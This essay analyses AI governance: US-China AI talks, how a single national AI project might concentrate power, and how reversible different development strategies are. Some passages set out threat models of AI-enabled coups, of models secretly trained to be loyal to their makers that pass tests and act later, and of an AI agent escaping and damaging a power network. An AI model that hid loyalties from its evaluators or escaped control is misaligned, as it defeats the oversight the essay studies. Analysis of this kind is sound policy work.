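The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, which they might do less readily if one of them launched a project to dominate the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that it is specifically about superintelligence. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese statement is almost identical to the American one but uses "AI" instead.

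The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese power network. Beijing might take the damage for sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Bessent said before the November summit that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

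Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

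Neither government has offered to restrain its AI development, and nothing they have announced limits training runs or allows inspections of data centres. Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In terms of the trust dilemma, the talks may make each side a little less afraid of the other, but they give neither much reason to think the other will stop racing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

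## Who would control a single project, and could its power be held in check?

Whether a victorious project would threaten democracy at home depends on who controls it. Its supporters say an elected government would be in charge, but that helps only if somebody outside the project can find out what it is doing and can stop it.

### How a single project gathers power

Merging the frontier developers would give one organisation all their chips, staff and income. It would also silence competitors, the people best able to catch that organisation doing wrong. Their engineers would work for the project, probably under security clearances, and might go to prison if they talked.

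Outsiders would lose access to the best systems under a single project. Competing developers sell their newest models quickly and cheaply because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A monopoly can release models more slowly, charge more, or keep its best model to itself. A newspaper investigating the project, or a senator's staff drafting a law to limit it, might have to work with a much weaker model than the project's own.

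The project would also grow closer to the executive branch. In Forethought's note on centralising, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect the American government to work closely with AI developers however many there are, but the president and senior officials have too little time to involve themselves deeply in five companies, though they could in one. The project would gain the government's spies, soldiers and legal powers, the government would gain the AI, and neither could easily refuse the other. In 2026 Anthropic was independent enough to refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court, but a president could replace the head of a government project who did the same.

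A single project that everyone expected to become so powerful would attract leaders who want power, and no customers or competitors could punish them for misusing it.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The plotters might be a head of state, military officers or an AI developer's executives.

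A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, and obeyed only the person at the top, there would be no one left who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, since a plotter would then have to control all of them. But having several suppliers offers little protection if the army requires each of them to build AI that always obeys the commander. For preventing coups, the number of projects probably matters less than whether the AI must refuse illegal orders.

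A developer's leaders could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would pass its security tests, be deployed in military robots or government offices, and act on that loyalty only when an opportunity arose. Models increasingly help to build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could spread from one generation to the next. If there were several projects, the leaders of one could tamper only with their own models, and competitors would have the skill to detect the problem. In a single project, every important system might share the same loyalty, and inspectors might have no uncompromised model of similar ability to help them find it. But more projects also mean more executives who might try this, so the chance that at least one model has a hidden loyalty probably rises with the number of projects, even though each such model becomes less dangerous.

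The number of projects matters most when people plotting a coup rely on exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers, gaining power until they could stage the coup. Their access is exclusive only if no competitor sells something nearly as good. If one of three developers pulled far ahead in a fast takeoff, its leaders would have exclusive access even though the other two still existed, and they might keep their lead secret.

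Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on argument. Plotters might hesitate because they would have to trust that the AI was loyal to them, and if alignment is hard, they could easily be wrong. But that difficulty would not make the AI any safer for everyone else.

### Private companies concentrate power too

Keeping several private developers might still leave most people with little say. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) objects that the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and changes the rules for its users whenever it likes. Users also can't take their history with one firm's model to a competitor, which weakens competition. The article calls a world dominated by such models "authoritarian in structure regardless of the intentions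 of the people running it". That is a strong phrase for companies whose customers can leave, though nobody elected those companies.

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026, which it made in order to sell shares to the public, shows how few people can control a frontier developer. The company will have five classes of stock, including these four, as described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

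| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary shareholders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

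The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company issues, even if they give away nearly all their own stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Four founders who agree can outvote all public shareholders combined. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose this voting power once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to the filing, buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

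The trust, rather than the founders, chooses most of the directors. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis written shortly before the filing, trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

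The trust's independence is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. The company has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace a board quickly.

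These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut corners on safety, as the founders intended, but they protect the public only as long as the founders and trustees deserve to be trusted. A president faces voters, courts, and a Congress that can impeach, which makes a president look more accountable than founders who appoint themselves.

But a president also commands an army, and a national project would have no domestic competitors, while Anthropic's founders have two close ones. Elected control was not very open in 2026 either, since the administration would not publish its framework for pre-release reviews of new models. The public could gain more say without a merger. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that public institutions should have authority to govern AI, and suggests that citizens could help draft the principles companies use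 to train their models.

### The public-ownership argument

Others think the public should own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share in both the profits and the control of AI, because developers built it from the writing, art and research of millions of people. He then introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock.

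The stock would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A 5% annual payout would give every American a little over $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

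With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not make one alone, and it might not even get half. Under Anthropic's structure, half of the Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the votes, so a law would have to override the founders' special share for it to get half. The bill would also give the same seven people control of half of every large AI company's shares. The companies would remain formally separate, but a president who managed to fill the commission with allies would have influence over all of them. That would remove part of the protection that comes from having several developers.

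Owning a stake in AI companies could also make the government a worse regulator. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warns that a public stake would give officials a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition, though the article doesn't oppose one outright. If a safety rule took 10% off the value of a $7 trillion fund, the government would lose $700 billion on paper, and voters might see smaller cheques. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* would therefore allow a stake only if the companies got no immunity from antitrust law, liability or safety regulation, and no preference in government purchasing.

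Some proposals go beyond shareholding. Schneier on Security proposes turning failed AI companies into national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, while local or regional bodies would separately run the data centres like electricity or water utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though none is a frontier developer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests converting the main developers into collectively owned non-profits. It also says there is a strong argument for nationalising or internationalising AI development, because all of humanity has a stake in the result.

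Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. If the comparison is right, it is also a reason to hesitate before giving a president control of AI. The left-wing magazine Jacobin raises this objection in *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), which points out that Donald Trump also favours large government stakes in AI companies, and says that the belief that state control would express the popular will "borders on pure fantasy". It argues that the people whose lives AI is changing, especially workers, should have real power over how companies develop and use it.

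Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are more hopeful about public shareholding, but they criticize the Trump administration for buying into more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate. The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and unclear responsibility, and remain vulnerable to patronage. Those findings are about ordinary state companies. Politicians would presumably be more tempted to interfere in an AI project that could help them stay in office.

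### A project that only trains models

A single project might be much less dangerous if it were allowed to do very little. In the training-only design that Forethought suggests, the project would build and test base models, and half a dozen or more competing companies would turn them into products. The project could not advertise, lobby, invest in media companies or charge customers monopoly prices. Only the project would be allowed to train larger base models, so American companies would not race to build them, but the public would still benefit from competition over products.

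The boundary between the project's work and the companies' work is hard to draw. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the project has to see what the finished version can do, including whether it can automate AI research. Its staff would therefore have complete versions of each model before anyone else, and a plotter among them would have the exclusive access that the design was meant to prevent. Much of a modern model's ability also comes from later training. The companies could race one another if they did that training, but if the project did it, the project would no longer be confined to the initial stage.

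A regulator would have to enforce these limits. The companies would help, since they would have the money and the motive to complain if the project favoured one of them or began selling products itself. But they would depend on the project for every new model, and a company that complained might receive the next one late. The companies also might never find out if a few officials inside the project secretly used its best model for themselves.

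### Cheap access for outsiders

A law could instead require the project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Customers would use the models over the internet without holding the weights. Hadshar and Davidson proposed this mainly to stop the leader among several projects from hoarding its capabilities, but it could also apply to a single project. This access would give journalists, courts and opposition parties abilities close to the project's own.

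Customers would quickly notice high prices or refusals, and a price regulator could act on their complaints. They would not notice if the project had secretly trained a much better model than the one it was selling. To find that out, inspectors would need to see its training records and account for its chips, which a secretive project would resist.

Whoever controls the servers can also cut off access at any time. When Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026, customers could only wait. People attempting a coup would presumably cut off their opponents first.

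### Compulsory sale of weights

Forethought suggests that a leading developer could be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles it. Buyers who hold a model's weights do not depend on the seller's servers.

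The resulting lag depends on how fast the technology is moving. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress. Various measures put open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones today, so a sale under this rule might leave buyers further behind than free downloads do now. During an intelligence explosion, effective compute might grow tenfold in a month. Buyers would then be only a month behind, but the difference in ability would be about as large as before.

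This remedy also assumes that other developers exist to buy the weights. If the state had merged them all, the buyers would have to be universities, allied governments or companies that use AI, and they would need their own large data centres to run the models. Every extra copy would also give spies another place to steal the weights from.

An agency would have to decide which models the project must sell. It could count chips, but to measure effective compute it would also have to know how good the project's secret algorithms were, and the project would be its main source of information. If the project stopped selling, buyers would keep the models they had already bought. That is an advantage over access through the internet, but a short-lived one, because frontier models lose their value within months.

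### Congress and the courts

The secrecy of the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for legislative oversight. An AI project would be too large to hide completely, but officials could still classify what its models can do.

Congress's best means of checking a single project is its control over funding. A project that needs new funds every year has to justify its work to get them, whereas one that sells AI services could fund itself. The limits Forethought considers include restricting the project's right to make money and requiring broad transparency about its capabilities and risk analyses. Members of Congress would also need staff who could understand what the project told them, and probably AI to help. If the project supplied that AI, Congress would be relying on the project's own product to oversee it.

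Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic could bring one because it had a grievance, a great deal of money and good lawyers. But a citizen who suspected that the project had built a hidden loyalty into its models would struggle to show a judge any personal injury, and the government could withhold the evidence as secret. Congress could help by giving certain people, such as an inspector general or the minority party's leaders, the right to sue and to see classified material.

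Judges depend on the executive branch to carry out their orders. Officials usually comply because defying a court could end their careers, and because colleagues would refuse to go along with the defiance. Both reasons would weaken if AI systems that answered to the president replaced those officials, so court oversight is most useful before that happens.

### Foreign shareholders

The Open Global Investment model, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in an AI company, would spread ownership beyond one country. Bostrom writes that foreign governments could then vote their shares. If the company were a public benefit corporation, which must serve a stated public purpose as well as its investors, they could also sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory if the US government broke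 its promises. Bostrom also imagines a lock that would disable the project's hardware if enough members of a fixed group of key holders agreed. MacAskill's international project relies on similar devices.

Shares alone would give investors little control. Anthropic's public investors could own nearly the whole company and still lose every vote. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

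Property law is a stronger protection in normal times, because investors, many of them American, would fight an attempt to take the company. If the United States took it anyway, foreign owners could claim compensation, but American courts would decide their claims against a government that had just acquired the most powerful technology in the world.

Foreign governments could seize a data centre without an American court's permission. That threat would be serious only if much of the project's computing power was abroad, and American officials worried about spies would object to putting it there. American officials could also copy the weights back to the United States before breaking their promise. The lock would be harder to get around, if engineers could build one that the project's own AI could not remove.

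### Does competition last longer than checks do?

Hadshar and Davidson object to all such designs because market mechanisms and legal limits inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A government can repeal a rule that makes its project share a model, whereas a company with close competitors keeps selling its best models without any rule, since it would lose its customers if it stopped. The objection is serious because the project could more easily ignore its limits as its AI improved, and the people who wrote those limits would be less able to enforce them.

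Competition also depends partly on policy, though. Antitrust law is one reason the three frontier developers are still separate companies. A president who wanted only one could steer contracts, chips and export permission towards a favourite until the others gave up. Market forces could also leave only one developer, without any help from the government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. With costs of $1 trillion per developer and total revenue of $2.5 trillion, two equal developers would each take in $1.25 trillion and make a profit, but three would each take in about $0.83 trillion and lose money. Two developers would be much better than one, but the failure of either could leave only one.

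A fast takeoff is a bigger problem for the argument. If AI began to improve itself, the leader might pull away from its competitors within months, ending competition even though no law had been repealed. Hadshar and Davidson recognise this, so they suggest outside oversight, cheap access and the sale of weights even for a world with several projects. Competition is therefore probably the more durable check if progress is gradual, but neither check is dependable if progress is sudden, as many supporters of a single project expect.

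Competition also restrains companies better than it restrains presidents. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, and in June 2026 the government held back OpenAI and Anthropic models. Even if there were several developers, they and the public would still need courts and a legislature to protect them from the state.

A policy that limits a single project's power can last if people with power of their own would lose something by its removal. Buyers who already hold a model's weights can keep using them without the project's goodwill, and a foreign government with half the data centres on its soil does not depend on that goodwill either. A promise in a charter is weaker because it gives no one outside the project this kind of power to defend it. Unfortunately, the durable checks put weights and chips in other people's hands, which makes both harder to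 protect from theft, and better protection from theft was one of the main reasons for having a single project.

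## How easily can each approach be reversed, and what paths lead from one to the other?

A government has to choose an approach before anyone knows how hard alignment is or how soon transformative AI will arrive. It may later learn that it chose wrongly, and some choices are much harder to undo than others.

### Six possible moves

In 2024, three governance researchers compared cooperative development, a strategic-advantage project and a moratorium, and judged how easily a country could move from each to the others. They thought cooperative development kept the most options open.

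| Move | Their judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development to a strategic-advantage project | Possible if needed | Cooperation commits a country to little that it cannot undo |
| Cooperative development to a moratorium | Fairly straightforward | Governments can tighten controls on frontier models step by step |
| Strategic-advantage project to cooperative development | Very hard | Arms races are hard to calm, and acting alone costs a country other governments' trust |
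| Strategic-advantage project to a moratorium | Very hard | A halt needs the cooperation of the rivals the project set out to beat |
| Moratorium to cooperative development | Feasible but risky | Some moratorium plans intend it, but better chips could make the restart very fast |
| Moratorium to a strategic-advantage project | Seems infeasible | None given |

Tightening controls step by step is straightforward only within one country. A moratorium also has to cover China. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is roughly that kind of cooperation. A government that tightened its controls without a broader agreement could end up with a moratorium that doesn't cover China,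 which might be worse than none because it would slow the careful developers most.

Ending a moratorium is dangerous because chips may have kept improving while AI research stood still. If chips became twice as good for the money every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 256 times as much computing power after a 20-year halt. Within months, developers could then make the progress that the moratorium had held back. To reduce this danger, governments could raise the permitted level of computing power gradually, or end the production of advanced chips. In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant thought that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as the plan, but noted that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would then matter much more, because nobody else would have many.

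A moratorium can also break down, so the judgement that a country could not go from one to a strategic-advantage project seems too strong. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. A government that left an AI moratorium could move faster if its chips were already in a few supervised data centres.

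### What stands in the way

Four things can resist a change of course: the law and ownership, the staff and facilities, the rival's reaction, and the capability itself.

Laws are usually the easiest to change. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks, and the company could resume sales because it still had its staff, weights and customers. Nationalisation is harder to undo because the government would have to find buyers for an organisation worth perhaps a trillion dollars. The officials running it would also have to give up control, a problem that Barnett and Scher say may arise in any attempt to abandon a national project.

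A merged project would be easier to split than most organisations in one respect, because officials could give each successor company a full copy of the weights and code. But secrecy rules might stop researchers from using what they had learned in classified work, and those who left when the project began might not return. The successors would also need their own data centres, customers and investors.

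Centralisation could make a domestic halt easier. Barnett and Scher point out that if only a few projects exist, only those have to stop. They think governments might need a "verification megaproject" to check that everyone else had stopped too.

The rival's reaction is harder to reverse. If China founded a national project in response to an American one, closing the American project would not close the Chinese one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib recommends that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a deal that binds both countries.

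Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. If Friedman is right, a successful strategic-advantage project would be especially hard to end by agreement, because the larger its lead, the more the United States would have to give away. The lead would also give American negotiators more to bargain with, but they would have to be willing to give it up.

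The capability itself is the hardest thing to reverse. Even if a government deletes a model, researchers will still know that the method worked, and the government may not know who has a copy. Cooperative development is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights, and a government that waits before founding a single project may lose the lead it meant to use. The 2024 comparison therefore slightly overstates how well cooperation keeps options open, since a government can switch to a strategic-advantage project only while there is still an advantage to be had.

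If a project did gain a decisive strategic advantage, nobody outside it could force a reversal. Its leaders might still choose one, but the other three obstacles would hardly matter by then.

### What is an open option worth?

A simple example shows how much the ability to switch can be worth. Suppose the right arrangement is worth 100 and the wrong one 40. A government that starts with cooperation, finds it needs a single project and switches late gets 80. A government that starts with a single project cannot switch back. If the chance of needing a single project is 0.4, the two starting points compare as follows:

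- Starting with a single project is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64.
- Starting with cooperation is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92.

Without any chance to switch, cooperation would be worth only 76, so the option accounts for 16 of its 28-point advantage.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a single project will be needed, and only half of attempted switches happen in time. The other half leave the country with the wrong arrangement.

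- Starting with a single project is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82.
- Starting with cooperation is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40) = 72.

The single project is now the better start because the government sometimes switches too late for flexibility to help. If every switch happened in time, cooperation would be worth 86 and would still be better.

With these values, starting with cooperation is better if the chance of needing a single project is below 3/(6 − 2q), where q is the share of switches that succeed in time.

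| Share of switches made in time | Start with cooperation if the chance of needing a single project is below |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 75% |

The numbers are invented, and different ones can change the conclusion. The example treats an unnecessary single project as no worse than an inadequate form of cooperation. Someone who expected the unnecessary project to end in a lasting dictatorship might value it at 0. At a probability of 0.7, starting with a single project would then be worth 70, and starting with cooperation would be slightly better, even though half of the switches away from it came too late.

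Whether a government can switch to a single project in time depends on how much warning it gets and how long the switch takes. If a merger takes 18 months and the first clear warning comes 6 months before an intelligence explosion, the merger will finish a year too late. A government could shorten the switch by drafting the law, agreeing terms with the companies and preparing secure data centres in advance. But a president who wanted the project for other reasons could also use these preparations, and a rival might take them as evidence that the project had already begun.

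### Drifting into a single project

A country could also move from cooperation to something close to a single project without deciding to. Suppose every leading developer is American, and the US government begins by helping them with security and testing their models. It then asks for early access so that its agencies can repair their own networks. Later it delays some public releases until the agencies have finished, and denies foreigners access to the strongest models. The US government took versions of all these steps in 2026.

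The government might next have the companies share their methods under official supervision and reserve their best models for government work. There is a sensible case for each step. There would still be several companies with separate shareholders, but they would follow one plan and serve the government first. The country would have moved most of the way to a strategic-advantage project, possibly without a vote in Congress.

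The 2024 comparison identifies two conditions that make this drift more likely. The first is that developers cooperate nationally without strong international cooperation, particularly when the leading developers are all in one country. The second is that AI improves faster than it spreads, which makes even a short lead valuable. When followers can catch up easily, the leading government has less of an advantage to protect and so less reason to close the companies off.

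Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI starts to affect the balance of power, and say they have seen no credible account of how light regulation could remain stable. They consider an outcome in which the United States uses a military lead to force other countries into agreements while private companies remain largely in charge. The United States would then be dominant without having merged its AI projects, and this would carry many of the same risks of war and misalignment as a national project.

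Outsiders could look for signs of drift toward a single project. Allied governments might lose access they used to have, or the gap between the models companies sell and those they keep for officials might widen. The wider gap would be hard to see without inspectors, so the independent evaluators that developers have promised to admit could also check for it.

### Is centralisation inevitable?

Forethought disagrees with people who think AI development will end in one project whatever anyone does. It considers three arguments for that view, based on economies of scale, runaway advantage and government involvement. It agrees with them that if centralisation were inevitable, it would be better to design a good project early.

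Economies of scale matter because training runs keep getting more expensive. Suppose the industry's revenue is ten times what it costs to run one frontier developer. If that cost triples every year while revenue only doubles, revenue will be just under twice the cost after four years, and two equal developers could no longer both break even. If revenue grows as fast as costs, the market can still support ten. Forethought concludes that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one. Markets do not always settle on the cheapest arrangement, and competition may produce enough new ideas to outweigh the cost of duplicated work.

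The stronger argument is that the first developer to automate AI research would gain a runaway advantage over all the others. Forethought thinks three remedies (outside oversight, cheap access and compulsory sales of weights) could reduce this danger to a very low level if governments implemented them well. That would be hard, because the rules would have to be in force before the leader pulled away, and none of them is in force now.

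National security pressure makes heavy government involvement likely, as Barnett and Scher say, but a government can be heavily involved with several companies at once. Forethought gives defence contracting and public-private partnerships as examples. Events in 2026 support this, since officials gained a great deal of control over developers without merging any of them. But that is only one year of evidence, and a much worse scare than Mythos might produce a different response.

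Answering the three arguments separately does not fully answer them, because any one of the pressures they describe could be enough to force centralisation. If each pressure had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 66%. That is a good reason to plan for a single project, and it fits Forethought's view that centralisation is plausible. But centralisation would still be far from inevitable, and a government that centralised early because of this estimate would give up its options in the 34% of cases where nothing would have forced it to.

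### Four cases from history

The American railways show how quickly a government can give back an industry. President Wilson took control of them in December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed the network, and returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920. The railway unions wanted to keep them in public hands, and Wilson's first railway chief had asked for five more years of federal control, but neither succeeded. Reversal was easy partly because the shareholders had kept their property throughout and the government had paid them for its use. The companies still existed, and most of the staff were doing the same jobs.

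The takeover was also quick, because Congress had given the president the power in August 1916, sixteen months before he used it. But the railways did not regain their old freedom, because Congress gave federal regulators much more power over their rates and finances. The comparison with AI is weakest on how rivals react and what capability the government gains. No foreign power took over its own railways in response to Wilson, and running trains for two years gave his officials no lasting advantage over anyone.

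Nuclear technology was harder to release. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that produced them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Ordinary legislation opened up the state monopoly after eight years, but only for civilian uses, and weapons have remained in government hands.

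Britain's response to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that the reaction of a rival, or even a friend, can outlast a law. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, but the Act cut their government off from American nuclear secrets. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States restored close cooperation in 1958, but Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

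Congress could separate civilian nuclear power from weapons because the two need different facilities and mostly different grades of material. AI is harder to divide this way because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help to repair them or to rob the bank. The nuclear monopoly also began when there was almost no private nuclear industry, so no companies were seeking the return of their property.

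Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill based his international project, shows that a shared monopoly can loosen in stages. Its founders signed only an interim agreement in 1964, when the American member held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it faced competition from private satellites and undersea cables, and Congress had threatened to restrict its access to the American market if it did not privatise.

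The planned renegotiation is the most useful part of the Intelsat example because it gave the other members a date on which to demand more power. But the United States could accept a smaller vote in a satellite company without endangering itself, and Intelsat's members could let competitors in without fearing that one of them would cause a catastrophe. An AI project founded to prevent such competition would be under pressure to keep competitors out.

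The Baruch Plan was a failed attempt at reversal. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mining. The Americans would give up their bombs only after controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the Security Council never adopted it.

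Both governments had reason to be suspicious. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one the year before. The same disagreement over who should give something up first would probably arise if a country with a leading AI project offered to share it. Chips might make the problem somewhat easier, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and governments could move towards an agreement in small, matched steps. But governments would still find it harder to check who had copied a model than who had enriched uranium.

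### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could decide beforehand what would make them change course. Supporters of a conditional moratorium have suggested triggers including AI that can fully automate AI research, AI that can copy itself and survive without human help, and clear evidence that a model speeds up weapons development. Another possible trigger is the first time a misaligned AI deliberately kills someone.

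A trigger based on a death would be easy for the public to understand, but it could come too late in a fast takeoff, and experts might argue for months about whether the AI had acted deliberately. A trigger based on automated AI research would come earlier, and perhaps soon, since the developers' employees who signed the July statement thought their companies could be close to it. Governments have not yet built the means to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher want them to do so now, arguing that people who disagree about whether to stop AI development should still want the option.

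They also ask how a national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. Its leaders could forecast the next models' abilities, set traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and train small models to be misaligned in order to study them. Failure to stop users from getting round a model's safeguards can also be a warning, because developers who cannot solve that easier problem will probably struggle to give the model more complicated safety properties. The June controls reportedly followed the discovery of a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

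A trigger can be wrong in either direction. In the example above, a government that failed to centralise when it needed to would get 40 instead of 80, a loss of 40. One that centralised because of a false alarm would get 40 instead of 100, a loss of 60. Warnings are often ambiguous, so it would make sense to start with a step that is easy to undo, such as a short pause in training, and to require stronger evidence before merging companies.

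A fixed end date for a single project's legal authority would be safer than one that depends on an event that might never happen. In 1918 Congress required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a ratified peace treaty, but the Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months had not begun when the railways went back to their owners in March 1920. They went back because Wilson and Congress chose to return them. If a single project's authority expired every two years unless Congress renewed it, its leaders would have to win a vote to continue, and its opponents could end it by blocking renewal. This would work only while the project still had to obey the law.

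### If Plan A's deal decayed

Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China that lasts from 2029 to 2040. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting eleven years. With a 2% chance of collapse each year, its chance of lasting would be 80%. At least two American presidential elections would fall in that period, and a new president might not feel bound by a predecessor's agreement.

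The planners' main protection against a breakdown is the threat to destroy data centres, which should strongly deter either side from openly breaking the deal. Gradual weakening of the deal would be harder to deal with. One government might admit inspectors a week late or fail to declare a few thousand chips. Both might raise the capability ceiling early because their companies wanted it. Nobody would bomb a data centre over any of these, but after several years of them the deal might restrain very little.

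AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race that the deal is supposed to replace to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. It also does not expect people to keep effective control as AI becomes superintelligent. If the deal failed, the two countries could return to that race with far more computing power than they had in 2029. The shift from cooperation to rival strategic-advantage projects would probably take months.

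Smaller penalties, such as holding back a shipment of chips after a late inspection, might stop the decay earlier. Threats to impose them are believable because they do relatively little harm to the government imposing them. They take months to have much effect, so they would work better when a deal is slowly weakening than when a government has already decided to break it.

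## When is each approach the better choice?

The three governance researchers who compared the approaches in 2024 also mapped when they would prefer each one, based on alignment difficulty (from 1 to 10) and the timeline. They judged outcomes first by whether humanity survives, then by whether it avoids a lasting tyranny, and then by how much room people keep for moral and political progress.

### The map

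Reduced to nine regions, the map looks roughly like this:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic-advantage project, or a moratorium if only two or three years are left | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic-advantage project or moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or a strategic-advantage project at levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
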